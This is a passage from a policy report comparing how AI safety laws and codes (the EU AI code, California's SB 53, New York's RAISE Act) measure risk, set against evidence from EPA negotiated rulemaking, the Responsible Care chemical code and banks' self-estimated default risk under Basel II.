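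| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Limit on release | The firm must judge the risks acceptable by its own criteria | None in the law, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | None in the law, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |

A developer in California or New York could therefore comply by reporting that no outsider had tested its model. The voluntary code has stricter requirements for external evaluation than either state's law.

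California requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This includes models that a firm has not yet released, over which the EU's powers are uncertain. The requirement might give officials earlier warning, although the developers still write the summaries.

### Did legislators really write these laws without the firms?

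Rules written without the firms measure more only in a limited sense. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, as the bill's sponsors, and no AI firms. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and anyone drafting SB 53 knew that he might veto another strict bill. Newsom gave a reason other than the firms' opposition for the veto, objecting that SB 1047 covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

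The firms' influence is clearer in New York. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. The governor could veto the bill, so the firms could concentrate their lobbying on her office.

The existing-practice hypothesis applies to legislation too, because the statutes also draw on firms' existing practices. According to CalMatters' copy of the SB 53 digest, a large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

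Neither state provides a clean comparison with the EU. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws, while the EU AI code fills in a statute that already required providers to evaluate their models. The code's chairs therefore had to decide who would do the testing and how well, without first having to persuade a legislature to accept it.

### What happened when US agencies negotiated their rules?

Since the 1980s, US federal agencies have sometimes used a procedure called negotiated rulemaking. An agency brings firms, trade associations and citizens' groups together in a committee, which tries to agree on a proposed rule. The agency then publishes the proposal for comment in the usual way. Supporters promised that the procedure would produce rules faster and lead to fewer lawsuits.

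Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises. He found that only 35 of the more than 47,000 final rules agencies issued between 1983 and the end of 1996 were negotiated. Twelve of the 35 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so he compared those with the EPA's other rules.

| Measure | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time to complete | 2.8 years | 3.0 years for other substantial EPA rules |
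| Share that someone challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all EPA rules |
| Same share, compared with significant rules under two major laws | 50% (6 of 12) | 35% |

An earlier study found that negotiation saved eleven months, but it included only four negotiated rules. Coglianese found a difference of only about three months, which disappeared when he added three rules the EPA had not yet finished.

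The lawsuit figures don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits. They also don't prove that negotiation provokes them, because if the true challenge rate for negotiated rules were 35 per cent, six or more of twelve rules would be challenged by chance about a fifth of the time.

Coglianese did not compare how much the rules measured, but some of his cases offer clues. In one rulemaking, the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power station near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted a 90 per cent cut, averaged over three hours. The groups and the station's owners agreed on 90 per cent, averaged over a year.

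The percentage became stricter, but the averaging period became longer. In an extreme case, a station that emitted nothing for eleven months and then ran without controls for one would release about 8 per cent of its former yearly total. It would meet the yearly limit but fail a 30-day one. Similarly, an average score across many AI tests could hide one dangerous ability.

Another case complicates the idea that firms prefer vague rules. After the EPA negotiated rules on asbestos in schools, an industry group that had signed a limited agreement sued, partly because the EPA had not defined a safe level of exposure. Firms may want a numerical limit when a vague duty could cost them more.

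Firms can also agree to duties that fall on others. In talks about coatings for wooden furniture, the participants listed chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry did not currently use. Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee sued over the list.

The best evidence that consensus affects content comes from a later EPA programme, the Common Sense Initiative. *Building Sector-Based Consensus* (Coglianese and Allen, 2003) reviewed its projects in six industries. Because participants had to reach consensus, they tended to work on training manuals and case studies instead of more significant problems. *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* calls this "tractability over importance" and warns that consensus also leads to imprecision and lowest-common-denominator results.

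This warning applies more to the disinformation code, which needed the platforms' agreement, than to the EU AI code, whose chairs could overrule the providers.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

Responsible Care was an industry code that set no targets, and nobody checked whether firms followed it. The main US chemical trade association created it in 1989 and required every member to take part. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had earlier killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation.

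The programme had more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that these set standards for what firms put in, such as procedures and specialist staff, but not for how much they polluted. A firm had to reduce waste continually but chose its own target, so in principle it could have met the requirement by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

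King and Lenox could test the results because US law already required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. They examined 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996 as follows:

1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol counted as much as one pound of arsenic.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit.
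3. They subtracted this estimate from the plant's reported emissions, so a positive result meant it was dirtier than expected.
4. They combined the plants' results for each firm and tracked how they changed.

Researchers found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to join.

This makes the comparison difficult, because dirty firms may find it harder or easier to improve for reasons unrelated to the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used conditions at a firm's other plants to help predict whether the firm would join. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join but should not directly change pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

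They also found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to that of similar non-members. The average for all plants was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so joining would have offset roughly a year's decline.

Responsible Care is only a partial guide to AI codes. It had no public authority behind it and no outside certification before 2002. By contrast, the Commission can fine AI providers, and the EU AI code requires model tests as well as procedures. Responsible Care most closely resembles the voluntary AI pledges. But researchers can't repeat the pollution studies for AI because they have no equivalent of the emissions register, which would give comparable figures for signatories and non-signatories from before and after a code.

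### When banks calculated their own risk

Binding rules can also produce poor numbers if firms do the measuring. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money (capital), which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate let a bank hold less capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of settings.

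Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a way to check banks' estimates of a company's chance of default. Supervisors approved the banks' models gradually, one group of loans at a time. The same company could therefore have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate was being used to set how much capital that bank had to hold.

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined how much capital a bank needed. A bank that would otherwise have put the chance at 0.38 per cent would have reported about 0.27 to 0.30 per cent. Across all the loans under the new system, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or 76 per cent more, if the calculation had used actual defaults.

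Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew these were risky and were not making honest mistakes. The gap was larger when a bank was short of capital or had more freedom in its modelling. Yet Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new system. The problem was worse among loans made after the reform, so the new incentives seem to have made the models less reliable without banks simply rewriting old figures.

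AI developers face a similar temptation. A firm that tests its own model may be able to release it sooner, or with fewer safeguards, if the score is low. It can get a low score by testing half-heartedly, without falsifying anything. The German method could also work for AI. If a developer and an independent team with similar access tested the same model for the same ability, a persistent gap between their results would reveal a bias.

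The comparison with banks is limited because companies default often enough for researchers to check thousands of predictions within a few years. No such record exists for loss of control of an AI model, so an error as large as the banks' could go unnoticed.

### Which conditions go with stronger measurement?

The table compares eight sets of rules by the conditions that might explain how much they measure.

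| Rules | Power behind them | Who wrote them | Data from outside the firms | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation code, 2022 | Voluntary, with a binding law on the way | Platforms | Little until 2025 | Platforms' counts of their own actions |
| EU hate speech code, 2016 | Voluntary | Commission and platforms | Test reports by civil society groups | Share of reports reviewed within 24 hours |
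| Australian standards | Binding | Regulator | Databases of verified abuse images | Systems for detecting known images |
| EU AI code | Voluntary, but fills in a binding law | Independent experts | Results from external evaluators | Model tests, with external evaluation by default |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Binding | Legislators | None required | Firms' own risk assessments |
| Ofcom's codes | Binding duties, with a choice of methods | Regulator | Evidence from consultations | Specific measures where the evidence is strong |
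| Responsible Care | Voluntary | Industry | Public register of emissions | Firms' assessments of their own progress |
| Basel II | Binding | Supervisors | Records of actual defaults | Banks' estimates of default |

Outside data is the factor most consistently linked to knowing whether rules work. Researchers discovered the problems with Responsible Care and Basel II because they could compare emissions and default records with what firms had promised or predicted. The tests of the hate speech code and the later studies of disinformation also relied on people outside the platforms. But outside data doesn't guarantee a strict rule. The emissions register existed throughout the 1990s, but the chemical industry chose not to set a pollution target.

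A regulator's power to act alone seems to help most when it already knows what to demand. Australia's regulator could insist that companies detect known images because they already had the tools. The power is also of little use without the political will to use it. California and New York had the power to require audits, and legislators had a text ready, but the governors did not want such strict laws.

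The evidence that independent drafters require more measurement is promising but thin. Independent experts wrote the EU AI code, the only one of these texts that makes external evaluation of AI models the default. But they also dropped all the code's KPIs. And because the AI Act already required model evaluation and gave the Commission a fallback power, we can't tell how much the experts' independence contributed to the result.

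The effect of a regulator's own testing capacity is even less certain, because none of the eight cases shows what happens when officials routinely repeat firms' tests. German supervisors could inspect and reject banks' models, yet the models they approved still underestimated risk. Reviewing a model may be a poor substitute for producing a second estimate. New York could try a stronger approach, since the RAISE Act gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). To check developers' results itself, the office would also need testing staff and access to the developers' models.
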